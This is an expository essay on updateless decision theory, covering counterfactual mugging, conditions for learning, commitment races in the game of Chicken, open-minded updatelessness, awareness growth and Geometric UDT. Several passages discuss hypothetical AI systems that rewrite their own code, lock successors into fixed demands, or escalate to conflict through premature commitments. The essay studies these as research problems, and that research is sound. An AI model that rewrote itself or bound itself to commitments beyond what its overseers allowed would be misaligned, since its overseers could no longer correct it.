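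To keep the totals finite, Demski assumes that the agent values later money less. If, for example, money counts 0.1% less with each week's delay, paying forever costs $100,000 in present terms on tails and brings in $10 million on heads, an average gain of $4.95 million. Discounting reduces each week's payment and prize in the same proportion, so it never gives the agent a reason to stop.

Demski suspects that many people who would pay in the first few weeks would feel foolish by the hundredth, having given up $10,000 for the sake of a world that never existed. He asks anyone untroubled by this to imagine the same deal with a binary digit of pi in place of the coin. One reader of his post would treat the two cases differently, acting on the prior for physical facts but updating on logical ones. An agent built this way would pay forever in the coin case but stop in the pi case once it had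 calculated the digit for itself.

The example is weaker as an argument than as an appeal to intuition. A hundred weekly payments cost the same as one $10,000 mugging with a $1 million prize. Anyone who would pay the $10,000 has no new reason to refuse the weekly payments, and anyone who wouldn't pay even once doesn't need persuading to refuse. Demski has conceded that the example mostly persuades people who already share his unease, and that Lizard World is a better illustration of the point.

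### Two conditions for learning

A UDT agent learns in the sense Yudkowsky had in mind when he commented on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, because it responds to new information as its past self would have wanted. Demski wants a stronger kind of learning, in which the agent ends up acting well in the world it is actually in, even if its early beliefs gave too much weight to other worlds.

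He states two conditions that would express this. Let P₀ be the agent's prior, and let Pₙ be that prior updated on everything the agent has learned by time n.

- **Learning-UDT:** for every n, there is a time tₙ after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility according to Pₙ.
- **Eventual Learning:** at each time t, the agent follows UDT with the prior P_f(t), where f(t) increases without bound.

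Learning-UDT covers n = 0, so the agent must eventually act as both its original prior and the updated versions recommend. This is possible only if they all come to recommend the same acts. In the weekly mugging, P₀ recommends paying every week, while any version that includes the result of the toss recommends refusing every week, so no agent can satisfy the condition, whatever decision theory it uses. Learning-UDT therefore restricts priors by ruling out worlds where one branch goes on affecting another forever.

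Suppose that, under the agent's prior, Omega's predictions get worse each week. In the first week, a decision to pay on tails is certain to bring the prize on heads. In the second week, it raises the chance of the prize by only 50 percentage points, in the third by 25, and the increase keeps halving after that. Paying is worthwhile if the increase is above one point. It is about 1.6 points in the seventh week and 0.8 in the eighth, so a UDT agent pays seven times, for a total of $700, and then stops. It still hasn't updated on the coin, but refusing is now better under both its prior and its updated beliefs.

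*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, from the same series as *UDT1.01 The Story So Far*, also relies on limits of this kind. It separates an act's ordinary effects on the future from its effects on the past and on other branches. It assumes that the second kind seldom matters, so the agent can keep a limited budget for acting on it.

Eventual Learning instead changes the agent's procedure. The agent still uses a prior to choose whole policies, but at time t that prior includes what the agent had learned by time f(t). If f(t) = t, the agent uses new information immediately and is updateful. Demski has a slower-growing f in mind, which would let the agent pay Omega over a fresh coin but eventually accept old facts.

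Suppose the prior lags 52 weeks behind the evidence. At each of Omega's first 52 visits, the agent uses beliefs from before it heard about the toss, so it gives heads a probability of one half and pays. At the 53rd visit, its prior includes the news that the coin landed tails, and it stops. It has paid 52 × $100 = $5,200. On heads, Omega would have predicted all this and paid for 52 weeks, a total of $520,000. Before the toss, the policy is worth

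0.5 × $520,000 − 0.5 × $5,200 = $257,400.

The table compares this with other lags over twenty years of weekly visits, ignoring discounting.

| How far the prior lags | Total paid on tails | Total received on heads | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lag | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 52 weeks | $5,200 | $520,000 | $257,400 |
| 520 weeks | $52,000 | $5,200,000 | $2,574,000 |
| Never updates | $104,000 | $10,400,000 | $5,148,000 |

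If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the 52-week agent never stops paying. Its prior always includes what it knew about Omega a year ago, but never this week's toss, so it averages $4,950 a week. Once it has known for a year that it lives on Earth, the lizards' reward in Lizard World also stops affecting its decision. As Demski wanted, the agent learns what kind of problem it faces and still pays.

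A fixed lag also gives arbitrary results. Suppose the agent hears about Omega's deal and learns that the coin landed tails, but Omega waits before asking for the $100. The 52-week agent pays if Omega asks after 51 weeks and refuses after 53, yet before the toss, being willing to pay is worth $4,950 either way. Demski doesn't give a formula for f, and says he isn't necessarily endorsing Eventual Learning as a requirement of rationality. He uses it to show that UDT can fail to learn, even though the claim that UDT solves counterfactual mugging assumes the agent has learned what problem it is in. He leaves open whether some broad prior would let an ordinary UDT agent satisfy Learning-UDT.

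### A reason in the prior

Demski has an imaginary critic raise the main objection. UDT departs from what is best in its own branch only when a large enough gain in other branches gives it good reason to. A learning agent eventually ignores that reason, so before the toss it would want to rewrite itself. Over twenty years of weekly visits, the 52-week agent expects $257,400 and one that never stops paying expects $5,148,000, so the first should be willing to spend up to $4,890,600 to become the second.

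The critic also objects to the other approach, because designers who build a prior that limits how much branches affect each other need some evidence that reality has such a limit. The Omega in Demski's story doesn't get worse at predicting, so an agent built to believe that it does would be wrong.

Demski concedes that reality doesn't forbid Lizard World or a weekly Omega. He compares a limit on effects between branches to the common assumption in learning theory that an environment contains no deadly traps. Nobody thinks this assumption is literally true, but an agent that takes every possible trap seriously can't explore. He also suggests that a limited agent may only be able to believe in finitely many connections between branches, so the limit would hold without having to be assumed.

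In 2024 he replied that he knew of no theorem showing that UDT would keep its own rule rather than rewrite it. Demski and colleagues have since sketched such theorems, but these assume that the agent's prior is good enough for choosing policies. He thinks an agent with a broad prior would probably rewrite itself because of its ignorance.

His central reply is that a reason in the prior isn't necessarily a good reason. He agrees that choosing by a trustworthy prior is at least as good as updating, and philosophers make the prior in counterfactual mugging trustworthy by stipulating a fair coin. But an agent with a broad prior has many beliefs that nobody has checked, and UDT makes it act on all of them permanently.

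The critic answers that an agent has nothing better to trust than its own prior. He cites Ben Levinstein's *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, which he takes to show that, by an agent's own estimate, its current beliefs are the most useful ones to have. Demski points out that this holds only in comparison with alternatives the agent can write out in full. Alice can think that Bob's beliefs are better than hers without knowing what they are. In symbols, she can satisfy

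P_A(X | P_B(X) = y) = y,

which means that if she learned that Bob gives X a probability of y, she would do the same. She can defer to her own future beliefs in this way too. The critic says that Alice can then treat Bob's beliefs as evidence, with no need for a new prior. Demski's answer is that she would have to consider every set of beliefs Bob might have, and those may be too large to fit inside hers.

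He then asks the critic to imagine building an AI that follows UDT and has exactly the right values, leaving only the prior to choose. The critic would give it the human prior. But people don't know precisely what their prior is. Suppose they have narrowed it down to two candidates, one of which would lead to a catastrophe, and the AI will be able to work out which is right. The critic agrees that the AI should then update on what it finds. Demski argues that we are in the same position, because we are still working out which prior to endorse.

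Vladimir Slepnev questioned whether this requires any updating, since UDT can already choose a policy of finding out and acting on the answer. Suppose an agent doesn't know whether it should value rainbows or puppies, and thinks the two are equally likely. If rainbows are right, making them is worth 100, and if puppies are right, making them is worth 90. A UDT agent would find out which is right and make that, because this policy has an expected value of 95, compared with 50 for always making rainbows and 45 for always making puppies.

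Demski replied that this fails if each hypothesis also assigns value to what happens in the other one's world. If rainbows count equally in both worlds under the rainbow hypothesis, and puppies do under the puppy hypothesis, always making rainbows is worth 0.5 × 200 = 100. Making whichever is right is still worth 95. The agent therefore makes rainbows even after learning that it should value puppies. He calls such hypotheses nosy neighbours, and thinks they are hard to keep out of a broad prior.

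Demski's reply works better for Lizard World than for the weekly coin. An agent can reasonably conclude that its early beliefs gave the lizards too much weight, but not that one half was the wrong probability for a fair coin, because fair coins land tails half the time. Eventual Learning discards both the lizards and the coin because it depends on the evidence's age. To discard only the lizards, an agent would need a way to tell a mistaken prior from a sound one that turned out badly, and neither of Demski's conditions provides this.

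### Committing with today's knowledge

*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, a 2025 LessWrong post, is less willing to defend UDT. It argues that priors are mistaken beliefs unless they capture something about reality, and that an agent with a bad enough prior may never discover that it is bad. Ordinary updating usually reduces this danger, because agents with different reasonable priors tend to agree as evidence comes in, but an agent that keeps acting on its prior loses that protection.

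The author spent a week talking to people who work on updateless theories and found no agreement on how early the prior should be. On the most demanding view, the prior dates from before the agent existed, because someone may have predicted the agent's behaviour when deciding whether to create it. But then the agent chooses its commitments knowing nothing about the universe except what pure reason can establish. If the prior dates from after the agent's creation, one can ask why the agent didn't simply commit itself then. The author answers that no agent can think through every possible commitment at once, so it has to work out later what it would have committed to.

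An agent following Dai's theory also keeps its early beliefs about mathematics, so according to the post, it might follow a stupid strategy forever because of one early mistake. The post's author wouldn't build a robot that way. The author concedes that a carefully chosen prior might help if it made nearly all commitments look bad until the agent was smart enough to judge them, but nobody has constructed such a prior.

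The post's alternative is an EDT agent that chooses policies using everything it knows now and then binds itself to them. LessWrong users call this "Son of EDT", meaning whatever an EDT agent would turn itself into. Such an agent pays Omega if it foresaw the deal and committed itself before learning how the coin landed. If it first considers the deal only after seeing tails, it refuses. It ignores the lizards if it already knows it is on Earth when it makes its commitments.

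But if it foresaw the weekly deal before the toss, it would commit itself to paying every week forever, as a UDT agent does. It might also rewrite itself as soon as it exists, when it knows almost nothing, and commit itself to pleasing the lizards. The author hopes that an agent would have to do a lot of mathematics before concluding that it should rewrite itself, and would know more by then. If not, the author recommends not letting a new agent modify itself unless someone can undo the changes and restart it.

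## Committing early in the game of Chicken

An agent that plans to commit itself would do better to learn more first, unless other agents might commit sooner. The standard model of this problem is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each can either dare (drive on) or swerve. Suppose that if one dares and the other swerves, the one who dares loses nothing and the one who swerves loses 1. If both dare, they crash and each loses 10.

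Suppose you watch the other driver, then dare if he swerves and swerve if he dares. This never ends in a crash, but if he knows that you will do this, he will dare, because that is sure to make you swerve. Letting your move depend on his gives him control over it. If he instead knew that you would dare whatever he did, his best reply would be to swerve.

Bargaining can raise the same problem as Omega's deal. Once the other driver has dared, you do better by swerving, just as the agent in counterfactual mugging does better by keeping its $100 after tails. A policy of daring anyway helps you only by influencing someone who predicts it. Omega is hypothetical, but people who negotiate over a price or a border regularly try to predict how the other side would respond to a hard line. Unlike Omega, the other side can also adopt a policy and hope that you will predict it.

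### Racing to commit

*The "Commitment Races" problem*, by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), describes a race in which each agent gains by committing before the other, and so commits before it has thought enough. Kokotajlo considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences, regardless of how a situation arose. Such agents threaten anyone they expect to give in, and they give in to threats they find credible. When two of them play Chicken, the first to throw the steering wheel out of the window wins.

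An agent loses the race to commit if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own. It can learn of a commitment by predicting it, so it can lose before the other agent has acted. If a driver works out on Monday that his opponent will throw out her steering wheel on Tuesday whatever he does, he has already lost.

Kokotajlo points out that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so the race gives agents a reason to fix their priors early. Suppose two agents do this before they have thought much about each other. Each thinks there is a 95% chance that the other will swerve for a driver who always dares, and a 5% chance that the other will dare regardless. Always daring then loses an average of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. Waiting to see what the other does loses 1, because the other will foresee this and dare. Both agents therefore commit to daring, and when they meet they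 crash and lose 10 each. Each did the arithmetic correctly, but settled its policy before learning what kind of opponent it had.

In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AI systems separately resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. System A counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution as bullying, and system B any demand above the Nash solution. Both are standard rules for dividing a gain, but they can disagree. Suppose each system could gain up to 10. A can gain 5 without reducing B's gain, but every further point for A takes 2 from B. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains, so it gives A 5 and B 10. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each system the same fraction of the most it could have gained, which is about 6.7 each. If A insists on 6.7 and B on 10, each regards the other as a bully, and when they meet years later they are locked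 into a war.

*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) gives a simpler case. Two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, and neither can check what the other has done until both have committed.

Kokotajlo argues that even agents clever enough to be dangerous could fall into such disasters, because they are under pressure to commit before they have done the thinking that would make them wise. They would all be better off if everyone thought for longer, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the rest. He also expects AI systems to commit more easily than people, since they can alter their own code. He wasn't certain that the problem is a big one. He recalled resolving to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and said he was now glad that he couldn't actually commit to anything then.

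*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025; ASI means artificial superintelligence) proposed that an agent not simulate the other agent until it has made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The remaining claim is that the method could stop a small overlap between the two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

### Learning without being steered

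Martín Soto argues that commitment races arise from the trade-off he described for digits of pi, which he thinks applies to every fact an agent might learn. An agent benefits from letting its actions depend on a fact when that fact matters, but other agents who foresee its response can use it to steer the agent. In Chicken, for example, a driver who foresees that the other will swerve in response to a dare can dare and make the other swerve.

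The trade-off applies to what an agent learns by thinking as well as to what it observes. Predicting what the other driver will do is a rough way of simulating him, so an agent that thinks about the game may learn something it would have done better not to respond to. An agent that notices this has a reason to stop thinking and commit to daring.

One of Soto's readers asked how updateless agents could race to commit, since each agent's program already determines what it will do. Soto answered that neither agent knows the result until it has done the calculation. Before then, an agent may believe that choosing to dare, or even declining to think about the other agent, makes the other more likely to swerve.

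Soto explained why it doesn't help for an agent to learn everything and then decide which facts to use. Suppose a driver has seen his opponent dare and is deciding whether to act on this. If what he has seen affects his decision, the opponent's move still influences his own, and the opponent can exploit that. If nothing he has learned affects his decision, he is following a policy he settled earlier, and a bad prior can hurt him as much as it can hurt any other updateless agent.

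Yudkowsky disagreed with Soto, arguing that an updateless agent needs to stay ignorant only if someone would punish it specifically for knowing something. He thought that anyone who does this should end up worse off for it.

Soto conceded that he had caricatured updateless agents as scared of information. But they still have to use their priors to decide which later acts may depend on which facts, and no rule gets that choice right for every prior. Two updateless agents with different priors may adopt clashing policies even if neither avoids any information. This seems to answer Yudkowsky, because an updateless agent never regrets learning, judging by its prior, but the two agents who each gave the other a 95% chance of swerving crashed because they judged by their priors.

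According to Soto, Yudkowsky also expects superintelligent agents to be clever enough to coordinate. Soto is less confident, because coordination gets harder as the agents get smarter. Improving a Go program makes it easier for it to beat a human, but no easier for it to beat a copy of itself. Smarter agents will find better ways both to cooperate and to take slightly more than their share.

Another reader proposed a policy for dealing with bullies. The agent first offers to settle who swerves by a coin toss, in which each side loses an average of 0.5. If it finds that the other has committed to daring, it dares too, just often enough that the other would have done better to accept the toss. If the agent dares 6% of the time, the bully loses an average of 0.06 × 10 = 0.6. The agent loses an average of 0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × 10 = 1.54, compared with 1 if it always swerved.

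Soto shared the intuition but asked why an agent would want to accept the extra loss of 0.54 once it knows the other agent has committed. He also asked what would stop the other agent from committing to punish this idea of fairness in turn. The policy should deter bullies who work out what it does before they commit, but it only adds crashes against a bully who committed without looking.

Soto doubted four claims about how superintelligences will behave:

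- Most of them will converge on the same level of updatelessness.
- That level will be high.
- They will all be able to reason from roughly the same position of ignorance, which would let them trade with agents they never interact with.
- When they do interact, they will easily reach agreements that leave no way to make one side better off without making another worse off.

He denied that these are very likely (more than 80%) and said he would even call them unlikely (less than 50%). These estimates are personal judgments, not derived from a model. One reason for them is that strong updatelessness resembles a risky bet. An agent that always dares does very well where others swerve and very badly where they don't, so more cautious agents may outlast it. But cautious agents may also lose most of their resources to bullies.

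He does think some knowledge is safe to acquire early, such as knowledge of safe Pareto improvements. These are agreements to replace a game with another that has the same strategic structure but better outcomes for the players. Two drivers could agree to announce "dare" or "swerve" instead of driving, and to burn money according to the result, so that every loss is half what it would have been on the road. The incentives stay in proportion, so each driver can expect the other to announce what he would have done if they had driven. Both can accept the agreement while still disagreeing about who should swerve.

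In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) consider agreements that let players destroy utility, transfer it to each other, or exchange it with an outside party through insurance-like contracts. In their experiments, these methods did substantially better than earlier ones. Such an agreement reduces the harm from a commitment race but doesn't end it. If both drivers announce "dare", they still lose 5 each.

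### A predictor who always dares

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) use Chicken to ask what a committed agent should do when it thinks of something it had overlooked. In their model, a predictor moves first, and an agent, Alice, sees his move before making her own. He foresees her whole policy and chooses his best reply to it. If she would swerve on seeing him dare, he dares and she loses 1. If she would dare anyway, he swerves and she loses nothing.

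Alice may instead face a second type of predictor, who dares regardless of her policy. Macé and colleagues call him crazy, though he needn't be irrational. He may have committed to daring because of some principle of fairness, or wrongly predicted that Alice would swerve. Let p be Alice's prior probability that the predictor is crazy.

| Alice's policy | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Average |
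|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 (he swerves) | −10 (they crash) | −10p |
| Swerve if he dares | −1 (he dares) | −1 (he dares) | −1 |

Swerving in response to a dare is the better policy if p is above 1/10.

Suppose that p is 5% and Alice is updateless. She adopts the policy of always daring, which has an expected value of −0.5. Then she sees the predictor dare. A normal predictor would have foreseen her policy and swerved, so she knows this one is crazy and daring means a crash. She dares anyway and loses 10, although she would have lost only 1 by swerving. Her sacrifice of 9 helps only the Alice who meets a normal predictor, who is better off by 1. This is counterfactual mugging with a payment of 9, a prize of 1, and a 5% chance of being asked to pay. An updateful Alice would swerve, so normal predictors would dare against her too.

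### A possibility Alice had not thought of

Now suppose that Alice begins without having conceived of the crazy type. Coming to conceive of a possibility is called awareness growth, as when a player discovers a rule halfway through a board game. Awareness growth differs from raising a low probability, because Alice had not yet assigned any probability to the crazy type.

Awareness growth also differs from thinking through a possibility one already has in mind. A person's awareness grows when it first occurs to them that the world might be a simulation. If an argument later convinces them that this is probable, they have only revised a probability.

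At first, Alice expects no loss from always daring, because every predictor she can imagine will swerve. Then she sees the predictor dare, and she thinks of the crazy type.

A closed-minded updateless agent keeps to its plan even when its awareness grows, so a closed-minded Alice dares. Such an agent is dynamically consistent, but it crashes into every crazy predictor it meets, however common they are. Its plan may also give no guidance, for example if a newly discovered rule forbids the planned move.

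An open-minded updateless agent instead rewrites its prior. Alice asks what probability she should have given the crazy type at the start, had she been aware of it. She then follows the policy that is best by this new prior, among those consistent with what she has already done. If she settles on 50%, daring is worth −5 and swerving −1, so she swerves. If she settles on 5%, she dares and crashes, like the updateless Alice who knew of both types from the beginning. The dare has made her think of the crazy type, but she doesn't use it as evidence that she is facing him.

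### Why the open-minded agent can be exploited

A normal predictor can foresee that Alice will think of the crazy type only if he dares, and that she will then change her prior for that type to one half and swerve. So he dares, and she loses 1, although he would have swerved if she had been closed-minded.

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if an adversary can do best by making the agent aware of something, after which the agent prefers policies that earn it less against that adversary than the ones it preferred before. They would like an updateless agent not to be exploitable, and to follow the policy that is best by the prior it holds after its awareness has grown.

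The example shows that an agent can't always both avoid exploitation and follow the best policy under its new prior. Alice can protect herself from exploitation only by always daring, which isn't the best policy if her new prior gives the crazy type a probability above 1/10. Macé and colleagues therefore define two versions of open-mindedness. One always follows the new prior. The other follows it unless doing so would make the agent exploitable, and then returns to the old plan. With a new prior of one half, an agent of the second kind always dares, even though under that prior it expects to lose 5 on average by daring and would lose 1 by swerving.

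They prefer the first version and accept that predictors will sometimes exploit it. If Alice had known of both types from the start and thought them equally likely, she would have chosen to swerve when dared, and normal predictors would have taken advantage of that too. By her better-informed prior, avoiding crashes is worth the loss of 1.

This is a good defence if the rewritten prior is sound. Suppose only one predictor in a hundred is really crazy. A closed-minded Alice then loses an average of 0.1, while an open-minded Alice who settled on a prior of one half loses 1 every time. She wouldn't discover the mistake by meeting more predictors, because both types of predictor dare against her.

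A reader of the post on open-minded updatelessness objected that Alice gives up value whenever she abandons a commitment against a normal opponent. The reader argued that if she knows her model is imperfect, she can allow for that from the start and commit more cautiously. The authors agreed that she should set aside some probability for hypotheses she hasn't thought of, but replied that this doesn't tell her what to do when she thinks of a specific one.

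Kokotajlo objected that the race to commit starts again at another level. If agents rewrite their priors whenever someone behaves in a way they hadn't imagined, others can race to commit to such behaviour. A bully could threaten an open-minded agent. The agent would refuse to update on the threat, but becoming aware of it would still lead the agent to give in. The authors replied that others can profit in this way only by making the agent aware of things it would have wanted to consider from the start. An agent that can revise its commitments also has less reason to fear thinking further before it acts.

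Kokotajlo found it plausible that changing what an agent thinks it should have believed at the start is harder than changing what it believes now. He wanted to see how much of the problem this extra difficulty solves, and was sure it doesn't solve all of it. It solves none of the problem against the model's normal predictor if a single dare raises Alice's new prior above 1/10.

An open-minded agent may sometimes want to become closed-minded. Macé and colleagues think this happens only if staying open-minded takes more computation, the agent expects open-mindedness to lead to beliefs or preferences that it doesn't now endorse, or others treat closed-minded agents differently. The last condition is the commitment race again, because others may find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which makes it a more effective commitment.

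For this reason, Soto thinks that open-mindedness does not remove his trade-off and is only a way of exploring which partial commitments look safe given what we know now. A reply to his post distinguished two cases. If the agent knows a specific reason why staying open-minded would hurt it, such as someone who would punish it, the open-minded rule can itself recommend closing its mind. If it knows of no such reason, assuming that open-mindedness will hurt it seems arbitrary. In its 2025 review, the Center on Long-Term Risk mentioned getting AI systems to think about open-minded decision theory as a possible complement to its work on safe Pareto improvements.

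### Beliefs that no earlier self held

Both the closed-minded and the open-minded Alice choose by a prior that leaves out the dare. Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, denies that rationality requires this. He draws on Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality, which treats an agent at different times as separate decision-makers. They mostly share values but have different evidence, and neither has to adopt the other's point of view. The earlier decision-maker can bind the later one if it has the means, but its intention alone doesn't bind or oblige the later one to do anything.

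DiGiovanni illustrates this with Parfit's hitchhiker, a case in which a driver will rescue a man stranded in the desert only if she predicts that he will pay her once they reach the city. The man would willingly rig up a bomb to blow off his arm if he failed to pay, so the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wonders why he shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni asks us to imagine that the man's mother finds them in the city, and that the driver, who is too frail to harm anyone, demands that she burn $5. The mother values her son's survival as much as he does, but he is already safe, so she has no reason to burn the money. DiGiovanni thinks the son is in the same position.

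By this standard, Alice should swerve when she sees the dare, unless something actually prevents her from swerving. DiGiovanni grants that it can be useful to convince yourself beforehand that updatelessness is rational, but he worries that people then overrate their intentions. If Alice intends to dare but would swerve at the sight of an oncoming car, a good predictor will foresee the swerve, and her intention won't help her.

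His argument counts more heavily against the open-minded Alice than against the closed-minded one. The closed-minded Alice keeps to a plan she once had, while the open-minded Alice defers to a prior that includes the crazy type, which no earlier Alice held. She can justify using that prior only by claiming that it is the right standard for judging policies, and a follower of Hedden rejects that claim. She can't say that she once bound herself to it, or would have given the chance, because she didn't know then what there was to bind herself about.

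### What probability the new possibility should get

Macé and colleagues leave open how to choose the new prior. The value of one half comes from the principle of indifference, which gives each listed possibility equal probability, and they call this example unrealistic. A more realistic Alice would consider how predictors come to be the way they are, for instance whether evolution might make some of them prefer to crash.

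The best-known rule for awareness growth is reverse Bayesianism, which Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013. Conditioning on evidence preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the hypotheses that the evidence doesn't rule out. Reverse Bayesianism similarly requires the ratios between the old hypotheses to stay the same when new ones are added. If Alice thought one kind of normal predictor was twice as likely as another, she should still think so after the crazy type occurs to her. But the rule doesn't determine how much probability the crazy type should get. She could follow it and assign 5% and dare, or assign 50% and swerve.

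The rule also has counterexamples. Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, recounts one by Anna Mahtani. You are staying with your friend Bob, a tenant, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think it is either Bob or the landlord, and give each a probability of one half. Since Bob is the only tenant you have in mind, you also give one half to "the singer is a tenant". Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. If the ratios stay fixed, "the singer is Bob" and "the singer is a tenant" must remain equally probable, so the probability that the other tenant is singing must be zero.

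This example is a counterexample to one version of the rule, which covers all propositions that don't contain others as logical parts. A narrower version covers only the most specific possibilities you had considered, and Pettigrew gives a counterexample to that too. You know nothing about your friend Jan's politics, so you assign a probability of one third each to her being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative. Then you learn that there are two kinds of liberal. You might reasonably assign a quarter to each of the four positions, as you would have if you had known about them all from the start. "Liberal" is then twice as probable as "conservative", although they started out equally probable.

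Pettigrew concludes that awareness growth constrains our beliefs much less than new evidence does. Someone who becomes aware of a new possibility may stop trusting their earlier probabilities because they based them on an incomplete list of possibilities. They may then set new initial probabilities over the longer list and condition those on all their evidence. The loss of trust is usually limited to related beliefs. For example, discovering a new political position needn't change what someone thinks about the number of white rhinos.

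Open-minded updatelessness includes only the first of these steps. Pettigrew's thinker conditions the new initial probabilities on everything observed, including the dare, while Alice uses her new initial probabilities to choose a policy without conditioning them on what she has observed.

In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson argues that ordinary Bayesianism can handle awareness growth. Many philosophers think it can't, because it would need a catch-all hypothesis such as "something I haven't thought of", which they regard as defective. On de Canson's account, becoming aware of something always means drawing finer distinctions among possibilities one had already covered. Alice would then already have assigned some probability to "the predictor dares", and would now be dividing it up. The usual rules would apply, but she would still have to decide how much of that probability belongs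 to the crazy type.

Indifference doesn't give her a single value of p, because the answer depends on how she divides up the possibilities. With one normal type and one crazy type, p is 1/2. If she separates crazy predictors who made a mistake from those who follow a principle, p rises to 2/3. If she distinguishes ten normal types but only one crazy type, p falls to 1/11, or about 9%, and she dares. A predictor who can choose which distinctions to bring to her attention can therefore influence whether she swerves.

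## A prior whose hypotheses bargain with one another

Alice has to give the crazy predictor some probability, and neither indifference nor reverse Bayesianism determines how much. Abram Demski's *Geometric UDT* (November 2025) proposes that an agent treat the hypotheses in its prior as parties to a negotiation and follow the policy they would agree on, instead of taking the prior's weights as given. Demski sketched the idea earlier in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, where he credited it to Scott Garrabrant and a LessWrong user called Diffractor. He presents the worked-out version as an explicit model of some of Macé and colleagues' ideas about open-minded updatelessness.

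### How two people share a gain

The bargaining rule comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950). A party's gain from an outcome is how much better off it is than it would be without a deal. The parties choose the outcome that maximizes the product of their gains.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack can swap belongings but have no money. In the best deal, Bill hands over a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, which are worth 8 to him and 9 to Jack. Jack hands over a pen, a toy and a knife, which are worth 4 to him and 20 to Bill. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, which is worth 2 to him and 1 to Jack, the gains would be 14 and 4. Their sum would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 56. Maximizing the product therefore protects the party that gains less. The choice of deal also doesn't depend on the units of utility, because doubling all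 of Bill's numbers doubles every product and leaves their order unchanged.

Nash derived the rule from a few assumptions about what rational bargainers would accept, including that they never settle for an outcome when another is better for both. He maximized the product only over outcomes in which neither side loses, and he considered only situations in which both could gain. Both restrictions matter for Demski's proposal.

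### The proposal

A Geometric UDT agent chooses its policy in four steps:

1. It divides its prior into hypotheses H₁, H₂, …, Hₙ.
2. It works out the policy b that an updateful agent would follow. This is the no-deal policy.
3. For each policy f and each hypothesis Hᵢ, it calculates the gain Gᵢ(f) = E(u | Hᵢ, f) − E(u | Hᵢ, b). This is how much more utility the agent would expect from f than from b if Hᵢ were true.
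4. It follows the policy with the largest product G₁(f) × G₂(f) × … × Gₙ(f).

The no-deal policy could be an EDT agent's, or it could come from Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts on it. Either way, the agent acts more and more on a hypothesis as evidence for it builds up. Each hypothesis then does at least as well under the bargain as it would have with an updateful agent.

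Demski points out that the chosen policy also maximises expected utility under some prior, so the agent still follows a form of UDT. He calls this prior "fair", and it can differ from the "honest" prior the agent started with. For example, it need not give heads a weight of one half, even if the agent believes the coin is unbiased.

### One mugging, then two

In the original mugging, let the two hypotheses be heads and tails. An updateful agent refuses to pay, so the no-deal result is $0 under both. A policy of paying gains $10,000 under heads and loses $100 under tails, so the product of the two changes is −1,000,000. Refusing gives a product of zero, which is larger, so the bargaining agent also refuses.

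Leong's symmetric case adds a second mugging on the same toss, with the sides reversed. If the no-deal policy is again to refuse everything, the products are as follows.

| Policy | Gain under heads | Gain under tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in both | $9,900 | $9,900 | 98,010,000 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 | −1,000,000 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | −1,000,000 |
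| Refuse in both | $0 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays in both. Each hypothesis gives up $100 for something worth far more to it, as Bill and Jack do.

This result depends on which updateful agent's policy is used as the no-deal policy. An EDT agent that considers its two choices closely correlated already pays on both sides of the coin, so paying in both gains nothing over the no-deal policy. Refusing in both loses $9,900 under each hypothesis, but the product of two losses is positive, so the formula as written gives refusing the highest score, 98,010,000. A commenter on *Geometric UDT* noticed the general problem and added that it could easily be assumed away. Nash's requirement that neither side do worse than under the no-deal policy does this, and Demski must intend it, since he says the bargain can only raise expected utility under each hypothesis.

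He had anticipated the refusal in the single mugging, writing in 2024 that the branch that benefits has nothing to offer the branch that pays, so the two have nothing to negotiate. But he hoped that some larger bargain would include paying Omega sometimes. In his toy example, the agent starts with $500, Omega will come five times, and the agent maximises the product of its final wealth on heads and on tails. The agent pays twice, which leaves it with $20,500 on heads or $300 on tails, for a product of 6.15 million. Paying three times would give 6.1 million, and paying all five times would give zero because the agent would have no money left on tails.

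That calculation sets the no-deal point at $0 for each side. An updateful agent would keep its $500, and compared with that $500, every payment is a loss under tails. Under the 2025 formula, the agent therefore refuses all five times.

### Where to divide the prior

The agent refuses the single mugging only because it treats heads and tails as separate hypotheses. Suppose instead that it has one hypothesis, "Omega tosses a fair coin". Paying then has an expected gain of $4,950, and there is no other hypothesis to bargain with, so Geometric UDT is the same as ordinary UDT and the agent pays.

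Dividing the hypotheses more finely also causes trouble. If tails is split into "tails, on a dry day" and "tails, on a wet day", paying gains $10,000 under one hypothesis and loses $100 under each of the other two. The formula as written then gives a product of +100 million, so the agent pays. Excluding policies that result in a loss under any hypothesis makes the agent refuse again.

Demski mentions a second formula that makes the division matter less. It raises each gain to the power of the hypothesis's prior probability before multiplying. If a hypothesis with probability 0.4 gains 50, it contributes 50 to the power of 0.4. Cutting it into two equally probable halves that each gain 50 leaves the product unchanged, because each half contributes 50 to the power of 0.2. But this works only when the halves gain equally. Heads and tails have different gains, so the agent's answer in the original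 mugging still depends on whether they are treated as separate hypotheses, and Demski gives no rule for deciding that.

### Worlds that make demands

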